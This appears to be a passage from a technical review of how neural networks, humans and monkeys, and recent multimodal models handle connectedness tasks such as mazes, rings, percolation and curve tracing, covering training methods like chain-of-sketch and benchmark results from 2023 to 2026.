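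Bayo, Honecker and Römer (2023), in *The percolating cluster is invisible to image recognition with deep learning*, trained a ResNet-18, a convolutional network, to recognise spanning clusters in 100 by 100 grids. It was right about 93% of the time, but the pictures covered 31 densities from 0.1 to 0.9, and at most of them the density alone almost determines the answer. Based on the published counts, a rule that predicts a spanning cluster whenever the density is above 0.585 would make 2,294 errors on the 31,000 test pictures, compared with the network's average of 2,282.

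The errors at individual densities support the same conclusion. At a density of 0.57, 127 of 1,000 grids had a spanning cluster, and the network recognised fewer than one of them on average. At 0.6, 169 grids had no spanning cluster, and the network wrongly classified 167 of them as having one.

Bayo and colleagues also altered the grids, keeping the density fixed, by drawing a line of filled squares from top to bottom or cutting a cross-shaped gap through the grid. The network reportedly misclassified all the altered grids. A rule based only on density would have correctly classified the denser grids with a line and the sparser grids with a gap, so the network may have used another cue as well, or the test may be flawed. The counts at each density are stronger evidence.

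Bayo and colleagues blame the small filters of convolutional networks, but their experiment did not test this, since the network had little need to learn anything beyond density. Ye and colleagues found something similar with random graphs, where neighbour counting persisted through training because it predicted connectivity well enough. Physicists have also found a practical workaround. In *Siamese Neural Network for Label-Efficient Critical Phenomena Prediction in 3D Percolation Models* (2025), an ordinary search algorithm first finds the largest cluster, and the neural network receives only that cluster.

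A transformer did better when it could not use density as a cue. *Interpretable correlator Transformer for image-like quantum matter data* (2024) used 16 by 16 grids with at most one path across and the same number of filled squares in each. The network learned to detect the path by comparing pairs of distant patches. The task was much simpler than ordinary percolation, but the result shows that a transformer can learn a long-range rule from small figures without that cue.

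### Which explanations fit?

Too little training data is the best explanation for the failures on closed squares, the only one of these tasks where researchers systematically varied the number of training pictures. It may also contribute to the failures on rings and mazes. Lotfi and colleagues used a million pictures for every task, so their results do not show whether ten million would have been enough. Data was not the main obstacle on Pathfinder, because the first training stage raised accuracy without adding pictures.

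Transformers can fail without large patches, since those that struggled with Pathfinder received single pixels. Patches may still have hurt the ViTs on the closed squares. Peng and colleagues enlarged every picture to 224 by 224 pixels, so a patch covered about seven grid squares at N = 37 and about 40 at N = 89. As the grid grew, each patch contained more noise and the gap became smaller. They also tried a transformer with one token per grid square. With 10,000 training pictures of each kind, it collapsed at N = 34, earlier than the ordinary ViTs. But this network was also small and was not pretrained, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of patches.

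Shortcuts explain the percolation result but not the rings and mazes, because a shortcut would have raised accuracy above chance, and the ViTs of Lotfi and colleagues never scored above chance. Globality fits their results best, especially the contrast between majority and parity. It does not explain the closed squares, where the globality degree is only 2 because two neighbouring squares of the outline already carry some information. That information is so faint, however, that a network needs many examples to find it.

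### Could the networks have represented the answer?

A failed training run shows a failure to learn only if some set of weights would solve the task. Such weights exist for most of the tasks Lotfi and colleagues tested. When the same ViTs also had to draw the solution during training, for example by colouring in one ring, large enough networks learned the 24-dot cycles, both kinds of maze and the parity question. Only the training had changed, and the networks still answered in a single pass through the same layers.

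| Task and network | What the failure shows | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cycles, mazes and parity, large ViTs | Failure to learn | The same networks succeeded when they also learned to draw the solution |
| Strings with 20 anchor points, all ViTs | Either | None succeeded in a single pass, even with the drawing |
| Closed squares | Failure to learn | Checks on neighbouring squares are enough |
| Pathfinder and Path-X, original transformer | Mainly failure to learn | Accuracy rose to about 88% with the same network; the remaining errors could be either |
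| Pathfinder at 64 by 64 pixels, two layers | Either | The network also made errors on its training pictures |
| Percolation, ResNet-18 | Either | Training rewarded a rule based on density, and nobody tested whether better weights exist |

The strings task is an open case. The strings have fewer anchor points than the largest cycles task has dots, but a piece of a curve, unlike a piece of a straight line, does not show the direction of the ends of the whole curve. The network has to follow the string through every crossing, which may take more successive steps than 32 layers can provide. Or the task may only be harder to learn. A version that draws the solution in stages did learn it, but that version runs the network several times and so has more depth.

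Vision transformers may fail on mazes for reasons other than low depth, which is a common explanation. *RoSeViT* (2026) reports that two ViT designs without repeated layers scored 0% on a benchmark of hard mazes, and attributes this to shortest paths of 110 steps or more, which it says exceed the networks' depth. But a network can cover 110 steps in seven rounds by doubling its range at each round, if it is wide enough to keep track of them. The benchmark also provides only 1,000 training examples. The 0% score could therefore come from a limit on what the networks can represent, from too little data, or from training that never finds the doubling method.

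## Does working in steps remove the difficulty?

A machine that works in steps can examine one part of a figure, use the result to choose the next part, and continue as long as needed. Minsky and Papert described such a machine in 1967. It decides whether a figure on a grid of |R| squares is connected using little more than 2 log₂ |R| bits of memory, enough to store two positions. They concluded that connectedness "has an inherently serial character". People also trace lines step by step. Neural networks that work in steps have learned tasks that networks answering in a single pass fail at, some after being shown the steps and others by finding the steps themselves.

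### Tracing a boundary with two positions

Parity is the simplest case where working in steps helps. A perceptron needs a feature that depends on every square, but a serial machine can read the squares one at a time and flip a single bit of memory at each black square.

The method for connectedness numbers the squares row by row. It relies on the fact that a figure is connected exactly when every black square except the first has a path inside the figure to a black square with a lower number. Following such paths from any black square eventually leads to the first one.

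1. **Search.** Go through the squares in order until the first black one.
2. **Scan.** Continue through the remaining squares. Skip the white ones, and skip any black one whose left neighbour is black, because that neighbour has a lower number.
3. **Trace.** At a black square i whose left neighbour is white, walk along the edge of the figure, starting upwards if possible and keeping white on the left. If the walk reaches a square with a number below i, resume the scan. If it returns to i first, the figure is disconnected.
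4. **Finish.** If the scan reaches the last square, the figure is connected.

The figure below lies on a grid of 35 squares. Numbers mark the black squares and dots the white ones.

```
 .   .   .   .   .   .   .
 .   9   .   .   .  13   .
 .  16   .   .   .  20   .
 .  23  24  25  26  27   .
 .   .   .   .   .   .   .
```

| Square | Left neighbour | What the machine does |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | White | Records the first black square |
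| 13 | White | Walks through 20, 27, 26, 25, 24, 23 and 16 to 9, which is below 13 |
| 16 | White | Walks to 9 |
| 20 | White | Walks to 13 |
| 23 | White | Walks to 16 |
| 24 to 27 | Black | Moves on |
| 35 | White | Reaches the end and outputs "connected" |

If square 25 is white, the walk from 13 goes through 20, 27, 26, 27 and 20 and returns to 13 without reaching a lower-numbered square. The machine then outputs "disconnected".

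The procedure also works when a piece has holes. If square i lies just to the right of a hole, the walk follows the hole's edge and reaches the black squares above the hole, which have lower numbers than i. The walk meets no lower-numbered square only when it follows the outer edge of a new piece.

On a 224 by 224 grid, storing the positions of the scan and the walk takes 32 bits, whereas merging the image block by block requires summaries of several hundred bits. Minsky and Papert assume that the figure's edges are simple closed curves. On lines one square wide, the walk can return to its starting square from another side before it has traced the whole edge, so the machine needs about two more bits to record its direction of movement.

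Testing convexity takes half as much memory as testing connectedness, because storing one position is enough. The two predicates therefore need similar amounts of serial memory, although convexity has order at most 3 and the order of connectedness is unbounded.

The drawback of the serial method is the time it takes. The machine can examine a square many more times than the three that Minsky and Papert give as the maximum. In a comb whose teeth point upwards, the walk from each tip goes round all the teeth to its right before it reaches a lower number, so the machine visits the last tooth almost as many times as there are teeth. The total time is still modest, since each walk is at most a few times as long as the figure.

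A parallel machine could instead simultaneously test every closed curve that might separate one part of the figure from another. The number of curves grows exponentially with the size of the grid, and Minsky and Papert called this approach "superbly costly".

### How people trace a line

The two patterns on the cover of *Perceptrons* are spirals so that a viewer can't see at a glance which one is connected. *Hiding Figures* describes a pair of drawings made from closed loops in which this was obvious, because the two loops of the disconnected figure lay side by side with white space between them. In the final pair, four spiral arms wind around a common centre, and the drawings differ only in which outer ends of the arms meet. One drawing is a single loop, and the other is two loops whose lines alternate from the centre to the rim, so a viewer has to follow a line to find out whether a drawing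 is connected.

In experiments that began with Jolicoeur, Ullman and Mackay in 1986, people judged whether two marks lay on the same curve. Their response time increased in proportion to the length of curve between the marks, which suggests that people follow the curve mentally, even when their eyes do not move.

People seem to work in steps even with solid shapes, not only with tangled lines. Jeurissen, Self and Roelfsema (2016), in *Serial grouping of 2D-image regions with object-based attention in humans*, used solid shapes to test an influential theory that the visual system groups a connected region of uniform colour all at once. People kept their eyes on a fixed point and judged whether a second dot lay on the same shape. They were right about 93% of the time, and took longer when the dot was farther away or close to an edge.

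The best explanation was a "growth-cone" model, in which attention spreads through the shape in patches. Each patch is as large as it can be without touching the boundary, so attention moves quickly through wide regions and slowly through narrow ones. In an experiment with wedge-shaped objects and 30 people, each further patch added about 22 milliseconds to response times. The model explained 72% of the variation in those times, compared with 49% for a model based on distance alone. With more complex, unfamiliar shapes, each patch added an estimated 24 milliseconds. The model explained 58% of the variation, compared with about 13% for a model in which attention moves at a fixed speed along the shortest path.

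The growth-cone model did no better than the other models for colour pictures or for cartoons with inner detail. Jeurissen and colleagues calculated patch sizes from the outlines alone, so they may have missed the effect of textures and inner lines. The evidence for step-by-step grouping is therefore strongest for plain shapes, which are also the most like Minsky and Papert's figures.

The model also explains why viewing distance matters little. A closer curve covers more of the visual field, but the gaps between curves also grow, so the patches become larger and their number stays the same.

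This gives a rough estimate of the time needed to trace a spiral. The lines in the final drawing of *Hiding Figures* are 7,200 units long in total and lie 20 units from their neighbours. A patch centred on a line can be about 40 units wide before it reaches the neighbouring lines, so a full trace takes about 180 patches, or four seconds at 22 milliseconds each. This is a long extrapolation, because the experiments measured differences of tens of milliseconds, but it fits the experience that nobody can judge such a figure at a glance.

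Slow tracing can be very accurate. Hong, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *VLMs Trace Without Tracking*, asked people to list eight coloured dots in order along a spiral. Everyone was right when the turns were far apart, and accuracy was still 98.6% when they were close together.

### What spreads along the line

Recordings from monkeys show a possible mechanism. The animals learned to look at the end of a target line while ignoring a second line. Neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process images, each respond to a small region of the visual field. They responded equally to both lines at first, but after about 130 milliseconds, neurons whose region lay on the target line became more active than those on the other line. This increase came later for neurons farther along the line. Where the two lines passed close to each other, the narrow gap delayed the increase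 only for neurons beyond it.

Researchers call this incremental grouping. The brain marks the line piece by piece with extra activity to group the pieces together. *A model of thalamo-cortical interaction for incremental binding in mental contour-tracing* simulates the process. The simulated grouping time also depends on the curve's length, and the activity stabilizes once every neuron along the curve has joined the group.

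An older view held that a narrow focus of attention moves along the line instead. Crundall, Dewhurst and Underwood set out to compare the two accounts in *Does attention move or spread during mental curve tracing?* A moving focus is like Minsky and Papert's walk, which stores only its current position, while spreading attention is like colouring in the line, which uses more memory but records everything reached so far. The recordings from monkeys favour spreading, because neurons near the start of the line stay active after the increase in activity has moved further along.

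Computer vision researchers studied the colouring version early. In Edelman's (1987) line connectivity problem, an image contains one or more lines, one of which is marked, and the task is to colour the marked line. Any line left uncoloured at the end must be a separate piece.

### Drawing the solution

Lotfi and colleagues' chain-of-sketch method trains a vision transformer to produce such a colouring. For the rings and strings, the network colours the loop that passes through the rightmost dot. For mazes, it colours everything reachable from the blue cell. For the pointer task, it keeps only the row of photographs that the digit selects.

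In the simplest version, the network draws only the finished picture. It is an ordinary ViT with one additional layer of weights that turns the last layer's vectors into an image. Training reduces both the pixel-by-pixel difference between the drawing and the correct one and the error in the yes-or-no answer. The network produces the drawing and the answer in the same pass, so it does not use its drawing as an input to the answer. Large networks trained this way learned every task except the strings.

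The second version, called inductive chain-of-sketch, works in real steps by running the same network repeatedly. At each step, the network receives a picture and outputs the next picture, an answer and a signal to stop or continue. The next step receives only the new picture, with no other record of earlier steps. Each new picture extends the colouring by one dot in both directions for the rings, and by a distance of ten for the mazes.

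This version learned all the tasks, including the strings, and it succeeded with smaller networks. It also coped better with out-of-distribution tests, in which the figures were harder than any in the training set:

| Task | Training examples | Test examples | One finished picture | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rings | 12 dots | More than 12 dots | 64.8% | 88.2% |
| Rectangular mazes | Easier mazes, with connected cells at most 30 steps apart | The ordinary mazes | 54.4% | 99.8% |
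| Pointer task | Two to four photographs per row | Five photographs per row | 48.6% | 82.2% |

Both versions scored at least 99.5% on new examples of the same difficulty as the training set, so an ordinary test would not have shown the difference between them.

The step-by-step version also receives more pictures during training, which might explain its advantage. To check this, Lotfi and colleagues trained a network to draw all the intermediate pictures in a single pass. It scored 64.8% on the larger rings, the same as the network that drew only the finished picture. The gain therefore comes from running one step repeatedly, not from the additional pictures.

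Two other details made smaller differences. At first, the network was trained only on perfect pictures, but during a test it has to continue from its own slightly flawed ones. When half of the training inputs were its own drawings, accuracy on larger rings rose from 85.2% to 88.2%. Without the stop signal, the network always ran for a fixed large number of steps, and accuracy was 80.9%.

### Why a step is easier to learn than the answer

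The globality degree of the answer grows with the size of the rings. But the next step of the colouring has a low degree at any ring size, because it depends only on the lines leaving the coloured part. The final answer is also easy to find in the finished picture, since a single uncoloured dot means there is a second ring.

It is less obvious why a single finished picture helps, because its far side depends on the whole ring. But a network can start with the parts near the rightmost dot, which it can predict from a few patches. Lotfi and colleagues saved the drawings at several points during training and found the staircase effect, in which the network first learned to colour the rightmost dot, then its two neighbours, and then about two more dots at each later stage. In the mazes, the coloured region grew outwards from the blue cell, although the training examples showed only the finished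 colouring.

The globality degree from the image to the answer can thus be large even when part of the drawing is easy to predict from the image and the answer is easy to read from the drawing. Training on an intermediate target gives the network a way to learn the task that it does not have when trained on the answer alone.

This spreading happens during training, so it does not show that the finished network colours the ring step by step when it receives an image. The scores on harder figures suggest that the network does not have a rule that can continue indefinitely. It has a fixed number of layers and learned to colour only as far as the training figures required. A step-by-step network can run as many times as the figure needs.

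Repeated runs also avoid the limit on transformers of fixed depth. A single ring of 24 dots takes about 12 pictures, because each picture extends the colouring by one dot in each direction from the start. With a 12-layer network, that is about 144 layers applied in sequence, and a larger ring would automatically get more. The number of runs grows in proportion to the length of the path, whereas the number of rounds in the doubling methods described earlier grows only with the logarithm of that length. Lotfi and colleagues therefore use more computation in exchange for steps that are easy to learn.

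### Networks that find the steps from rewards

A recurrent network, like the one Linsley and colleagues trained on Pathfinder, can in principle keep spreading a mark along a line for as long as necessary. In *Recurrent neural networks that learn multi-step visual routines with reinforcement learning* (2024), Mollard, Wacongne and colleagues trained such networks with even less guidance, giving them only a reward after each correct choice.

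Each image was a 15-by-15 pixel grid with two curves. One curve started with a red pixel, and the network had to select the blue pixel at its other end. The curves were three pixels long at first and grew by one pixel whenever accuracy reached 85%, up to nine pixels. All 24 networks learned the task, after 19,000 trials on average.

The networks had learned the colouring method. Activity increased first at the red pixel and then spread along the curve to the blue one, much as it does in the monkeys' visual cortex. The smallest number of rounds needed for 85% accuracy rose from two for curves of five pixels to 13 for curves of nine. The networks also did better than chance on curves of 13 pixels, and they could trace spirals of up to 25 pixels. A network of the same design without recurrent connections failed on any curve longer than three pixels.

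The gradual increase in length mattered because of how the networks learn. After each choice, a learning signal travels back along the selected curve, from the blue pixel towards the red one, and marks the connections that led to the choice. On curves much longer than those the network has already trained on, the signal fades before it reaches the red pixel, so training fails. This is a recurrent form of the staircase effect, in which learning each length makes the next one learnable.

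In these networks the extra activity also weakened as it spread, which limited how far they could trace a curve. Mollard, Bohte and Roelfsema (2026), in *How the visual brain can learn to parse images*, solved this with a circuit modelled on the mouse visual cortex. In their network, inhibition normally suppresses every unit, and spreading activity removes the inhibition from the next unit along the curve. A unit can never become more active than its own input allows, so activity neither fades nor grows without limit. After training on curves of at most seven pixels, all five networks were right on all 15 new curves of 30 pixels. This is a small test, but the result is much stronger than the earlier networks'.

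The circuit also makes it easier to decide when to stop. The looped transformer of Yang and colleagues fails if it repeats its layer too often, because separate pieces begin to look connected. Once the network of Mollard and colleagues has marked the whole curve, further rounds change nothing. The chain-of-sketch network has to learn its stop signal from examples.

Their network works at four scales, from fine to coarse, and marks a curve at the coarsest scale that still separates it from its neighbour. This makes it faster where the curves are far apart and slower at narrow gaps, as in people and monkeys. After a little more training on solid shapes, the network explained 55% of the variation in the response times that Jeurissen and colleagues reported. The growth-cone model explained 63%, and noise in the data would limit even a perfect model to about 67%. The network fit the data less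 well with only two or three scales.

### Does someone have to supply the steps?

The main objection to chain-of-sketch is that it gives the network the solution. The training pictures have to come from a program that can already solve each maze, and they show the network a search algorithm one step at a time. The results show that a vision transformer can learn to carry out a colouring procedure and apply it to harder cases, but not that it can discover the procedure. Without any drawings, the same networks did no better than chance.

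Other networks had less help:

| Network | What training supplied | What the network had to find |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-sketch, step by step | Every intermediate picture and when to stop | How to draw the next picture |
| Chain-of-sketch, one picture | The finished colouring | How to extend the colouring from the start |
| Looped transformer of Yang and colleagues | Correct answers on short paths | How to combine information about neighbours |
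| Recurrent networks of Mollard and colleagues, 2024 | Rewards, on curves that slowly became longer | Where to start a mark and how to spread it |

A model can learn the steps without being shown them, as in the last two rows. The six-layer transformer of Saparov and colleagues also did this, learning to merge sets of reachable vertices from examples that gave only the next vertex on the path.

But the networks that found step-by-step methods had help from their design or training. The 2024 networks had connections only between neighbouring positions, and a built-in gate stopped extra activity from entering empty parts of the image, so activity could hardly spread anywhere except along a curve. The 2026 network had even more help, because part of it was first trained separately to recognise where nearby pixels formed a single straight line. When Mollard and colleagues trained both parts together,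 the networks did not reliably learn to use all the scales. Yang and colleagues used a simplified layer designed for comparing lists of neighbours, and Saparov and colleagues needed hundreds of millions of carefully balanced examples.

A standard vision transformer has none of these advantages. Any patch can attend to any other, nothing in the architecture favours spreading along a line, and the layers have separate weights, so a step learned in one layer is not available in the next. This flexibility helps with photographs, but it gives training far more possible procedures to search.

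The choice of examples may be able to replace the drawings, since small rings in the training data helped the transformer of Abbe and colleagues learn larger ones from answers alone. A similar experiment with pictures, starting a network with repeated layers on short strings and small mazes, would show whether vision transformers can find the colouring procedure for themselves. Monkeys learn curve tracing in much the same way, from rewards and starting with short curves, and they still need weeks or months of practice with thousands of trials a day.

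## Can current multimodal models tell whether things are connected?

The newest general-purpose models can often tell what is connected in clean, computer-drawn pictures. On realistic pictures, models from mid-2026 failed almost every such task, though people found them easy.

Unlike the vision transformers trained only on rings or mazes, current multimodal models combine an image encoder, usually a ViT, with a language model. The encoder turns the picture into a list of vectors. The language model takes these vectors and a written question and writes an answer, often after thousands of words of reasoning. It can therefore work in steps, but it normally reasons in words about a picture that the encoder has processed only once.

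### The newest models on clean drawings

Han, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AdaLoop*, tested leading models on six kinds of computer-generated puzzle. Four of these depend on connections: mazes, tracing a path, metro maps, and puzzles based on Flow Free, a game in which paths join dots of the same colour. Each model used its highest reasoning setting, with no tools and no time limit. The table gives the percentage of answers that were exactly right, based on about 60 pictures of each kind.

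| Model | Mazes | Path tracing | Metro maps | Flow Free | All six kinds | All six, harder or altered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 63.3 | 83.3 | 95.0 | 95.0 | 86.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 78.3 | 85.0 | 91.7 | 95.0 | 82.2 | 71.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 83.3 | 55.0 | 62.8 | 40.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 31.7 | 36.7 | 33.3 | 0.0 | 29.2 | 15.3 |

Mazes were the hardest of the four connection tasks for the three best models. Three small open models with no training on the puzzles scored about 30% on the mazes and less than 17% on the other three tasks, so a model can probably score 30% on the mazes without any tracing. More reasoning did not make up for weaker vision. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote about 31,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer but did worse on all four connection tasks than GPT-6 Astra, which wrote about 2,900.

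The comparison does not include people. Because it uses so few pictures, the gap between 63.3% and 78.3% on the mazes could be partly chance. The results date from October 2026, before GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 came out.

A November test reported in *Seeing the Invisible* (2026) found a similar weakness in a different setting. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol read and predicted maps of radio signal strength correctly in roughly nine out of ten cases. But when they had to judge from the layout alone whether the signal had a direct or one-wall path, they were right only 76.5% and 61.8% of the time, respectively. GPT-6 Astra did about equally well whether or not there was a path, while most of the other models almost always answered yes or almost always answered no. Whether a wall blocks a straight line is a question like convexity, which a perceptron of order 3 can answer, so some of the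 errors must come from difficulty reading exact positions in a picture, not from any special difficulty with connectedness.

Results for models from before the autumn of 2026 may understate what the newest ones can do, because the models are changing quickly. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with people in September on a broader set of tests. In two-dimensional spatial reasoning, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.0 and people 95.8, while Claude Fable 5, released in June, scored 79.3. In visual logic, the scores were 81.1 for GPT-6 Astra, 87.0 for people and 61.3 for Claude Fable 5.

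### Results from 2025

Models did much worse a year earlier. Lotfi and colleagues, who trained ViTs to solve mazes by drawing the solution, also tested GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini. All three scored close to chance on rings of 10 dots and mazes of 6 by 6 cells. The ViTs, though far smaller models, had handled much larger rings and mazes.

Zhou, Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *TopoPerception*, asked seven models to choose the correct topological description of a picture from five options. The pictures were random patterns of 29 by 29 pixels, with 100 of each of three types. The question and the options never changed, and two of the options were always wrong. Random guessing would score 20% among all five options and 33.3% among the three possible ones. No model scored above 33.3%.

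Within each company's family of models, those with stronger reasoning scored lower. Zhou and colleagues suggest that reasoning in words may distort what a model perceives, but their data support a simpler explanation. Each model distributed its answers over the options in nearly the same way for every type of picture. If a model's answers don't depend on the picture, its expected accuracy is one third of the share of its answers that fall on the three possible options.

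| Model | Accuracy | Share of answers on the three possible options, if the model ignored the picture |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 66% |
| o4-mini | 19.7% | 59% |
| o3 | 12.0% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 30.0% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 24.3% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.7% | 92% |

This fits o3's strong preference for one of the two options that are always wrong. The reasoning models' lower scores therefore reflect a different guessing bias and are not evidence of worse perception. The test has no human baseline.

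Zhou and colleagues also argue that their test leaves no local shortcuts, because topological properties do not depend on local features. This is too strong as a general claim, since the Euler number is a topological property and can be calculated from small windows of the picture. However, the models showed no sign of using any shortcut, because their answers hardly depended on the picture.

### Following one line among others

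Tests from 2026 checked more directly whether models can use connections, by requiring them to follow a line. Hong and colleagues, whose spirals people traced almost without error, began with a simpler picture, a circuit board with wires leading to components. Berman and Deng had used a similar test in 2025 to study whether models can combine distant parts of an image. Their wires differed in colour and could cross, so a model could sometimes match colours instead of following a wire. Hong and colleagues made all the wires the same colour, removed the crossings, and put coloured dots along each wire. The model had to list the dots on a wire in order and name the component at its end.

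The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, was right on 76.7% of the 354 wires, while GPT-5.4 scored 51.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 12.5%. In 40% to 54% of the errors, a model started on the correct wire and then switched to a nearby one.

The spirals measure the effect of nearby lines more precisely. They all have the same total length and eight dots of different colours, but the number of turns rises from about one and a half to about two and a half, so the turns lie closer together.

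| Solver | Widely spaced turns | Closely spaced turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94.7% | 20.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.0% | 48.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 91.3% | 8.7% |
| Ten people | 100.0% | 98.6% |

The models had to answer immediately in this test, without writing out any reasoning. When Hong and colleagues allowed reasoning, GPT-5.4 gained 55.5 percentage points on the tightest spirals, reaching roughly three quarters accuracy, while most other models gained little. On loose spirals, GPT-5.4 described the line from dot to dot, but on tight ones it divided the spiral into rings and tried to work out how they joined. Its reasoning grew from about 500 tokens to about 3,400 as the spirals tightened.

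Low resolution does not explain the failures. In the one model whose patches Hong and colleagues could inspect, no patch contained more than one dot. Doubling the width and height of the tightest spirals raised GPT-5.4's accuracy only from 20.3% to 22.0%. Instructions did not help much, even though the models could write a correct tracing procedure, which was to start at S, follow the visible line to the next dot, and repeat.

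Each step of this procedure needs only the stretch of line between two neighbouring dots. A model lists the colours one at a time, so it runs its language model again for every dot. The task is therefore already divided into easy steps, but the models had difficulty carrying out a single step reliably when another line was close by.

### Realistic pictures

The lowest scores come from ActiveVision, a test of 17 tasks with five pictures each, which Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *An Exam for Active Observers*, published in July. A program first draws an exact figure and computes the answer. An image generator then redraws the figure as a realistic scene, for example turning tangled loops into ropes on driftwood. Four of the tasks bear closely on connectedness:

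| Task (right answers out of 5) | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.5 Flash | People, average of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count the separate pieces of a graph | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4.7 |
| Count the separate regions of a colour | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Count the closed loops in a tangle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
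| Find which two openings of a maze a path joins | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| **All 17 tasks, out of 85** | 9 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 81.7 |

GPT-5.5 solved 10.6% of all the items and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%, while people solved 96.1%, taking about half a minute per item. People who saw only the realistic version usually agreed with the program, so the image generator rarely changed the correct answer.

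Five pictures per task are too few to measure a model's accuracy on that task. A model that was right 30% of the time would miss all five about one time in six. The overall totals are more reliable, and they are so low that the models may not have used the pictures at all. GPT-5.5 solved two of the 85 items without any picture, and also two with the pictures when it did no reasoning. At its highest reasoning setting it solved nine, at nearly a hundred times the cost per item.

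In the counting tasks, models undercounted, and by more as the pictures became more crowded. In the three tasks that required listing what lies along a path, models usually went wrong within the first one or two moves and never completed a path correctly in 18 runs. On the spirals, by contrast, GPT-5.4 named the first dot correctly 93% of the time even when the turns were closest. The realistic scenes add crossings, shadows and textures, so a model can fail before it has found the line.

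For this reason, the much higher scores in October do not measure progress alone. Han and colleagues tested newer models, but on clean drawings.

### Why code works on clean pictures and fails on realistic ones

A model that can write and run programs can use a simple one to check whether a figure is connected, without having to judge by eye. The standard method, flood fill, spreads a colour from one black square through neighbouring black squares, much as the chain-of-sketch networks learned to do. The figure is connected if no black square is left uncoloured. Flood fill is correct for every figure on a grid, including the spirals on the cover of *Perceptrons*, and examines each square only a few times.

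To use flood fill, a program must first decide which squares are black. In a clean drawing, it can compare each pixel's brightness with a threshold. In a photograph of a hedge maze, a shadowed piece of hedge may be as dark as the path, and a sunlit piece of path as bright as the hedge. Such mistakes matter for connectedness because one wrong pixel can join two pieces or cut one in half. Suppose a wall has 1,000 places where a single wrong pixel would open a gap, and a program gets each of them right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others. It will get all of them right only 37% of the time. Smoothing the picture closes some false gaps, but it can also close real ones.

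Zhang and colleagues gave the same 85 pictures to three coding agents, which are models that write programs, run them and inspect the results.

| Agent | All tasks, out of 85 | Following paths, out of 25 | Tangled loops, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 32 (37.6%) | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 21 (24.7%) | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Code with Fable 5 | 43 (50.6%) | 10 | 0 |

The agents improved most on tasks that require comparing shapes, where a program can cut out a template and measure it. They took 12 to 15 minutes and cost $2.74 to $7.63 per picture.

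In one maze, an agent's program classified a shadowed hedge as a corridor. Its flood fill then passed through it and joined two openings that the hedge separates, and the agent accepted the result. The agent had drawn the path over the picture, so looking at the drawing would have revealed the mistake.

Another agent had to count the enclosed regions in a network of beads and strands laid on cobblestones. If a network is in one piece and its strands do not cross, the number of enclosed regions is the number of strands minus the number of beads plus 1. This network had 77 strands and 68 beads, so it enclosed 77 − 68 + 1 = 10 regions. Because of the cobblestones, the program found only 67 strands and 56 beads, and the agent applied the correct formula to these wrong counts and answered 67 − 56 + 1 = 12.

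A plain flood fill can't separate tangled loops, even in a clean drawing, because the loops' pixels touch where they cross and it treats them as one piece. A program has to determine at every crossing which strand continues on the other side, and one mistake can merge two loops or split one. The strings task of Lotfi and colleagues has the same difficulty.

Models can also use a tool to draw on the picture, which is closer to the chain-of-sketch method. *Paint What You See* (2026) tested models that could paint strokes on a picture and undo them. GPT-5.5 solved a simple maze perfectly after undoing 25 strokes, which suggests that it detected when its path had hit a wall. Gemini 3.1 Pro also used undo only on mazes, 87 times, but scored 0.183 out of 1 on the simple one. No model solved the harder maze.

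### Which part of the model fails?

A wrong answer from a multimodal model could come from the image encoder, the language model, the connection between them, or training data with few pictures of this kind. These failures therefore do not prove a limit on transformers. Finding the cause requires looking inside a model or retraining it.

Hong and colleagues studied the internals of Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model with public weights. Each of their pictures shows a straight line with four coloured dots, either alone or beside one or two parallel lines. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a fact from a network's internal vectors. One probe was trained to predict a dot's colour from the encoder's vectors at that dot, and another to predict the colour of the next dot along the line.

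| Lines beside the one to follow | Model lists the dots correctly | Probe names the dot's own colour | Probe names the next dot's colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 57.0% |
| One | 98% | 100% | 48.4% |
| Two | 28% | 100% | 36.6% |

Guessing the next colour would succeed about 14% of the time. The encoder therefore records what is at each point very well, but it records where the line goes next much less well, especially when other lines are near. Larger encoders from the same two families did little better.

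The probe is only indirect evidence about the cause. When Hong and colleagues removed the two neighbouring lines but kept their coloured dots, the second probe's accuracy still fell to 46.6%, although the model listed the dots correctly 99.3% of the time. About half of the probe's decline therefore came from the extra colours, which did not impair the model's answers. With only one line, the model made no mistakes, although the probe was right only 57% of the time. The language model must have found the continuation elsewhere, perhaps by combining vectors from several patches. Low probe accuracy at one point does not show that the encoder has lost the information altogether.

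A separate experiment gives stronger evidence that nearby lines interfere. Hong and colleagues used parallel paths with matching colours and found that covering a dot on a neighbouring path raised accuracy from 76.5% to 90.0%. Covering a random empty patch did not change accuracy.

Retraining shows that much of the failure lies outside the encoder. Han and colleagues trained PaliGemma 2, a small open model with about three billion weights, on 100,000 examples of each of their six puzzles, without changing the encoder's weights. Accuracy on ordinary mazes rose from 32.7% to 70.8% when they trained only the encoder's connection to the language model and small additions to the language model. The encoder must therefore already have supplied enough information to solve many mazes that the model got wrong before this training.

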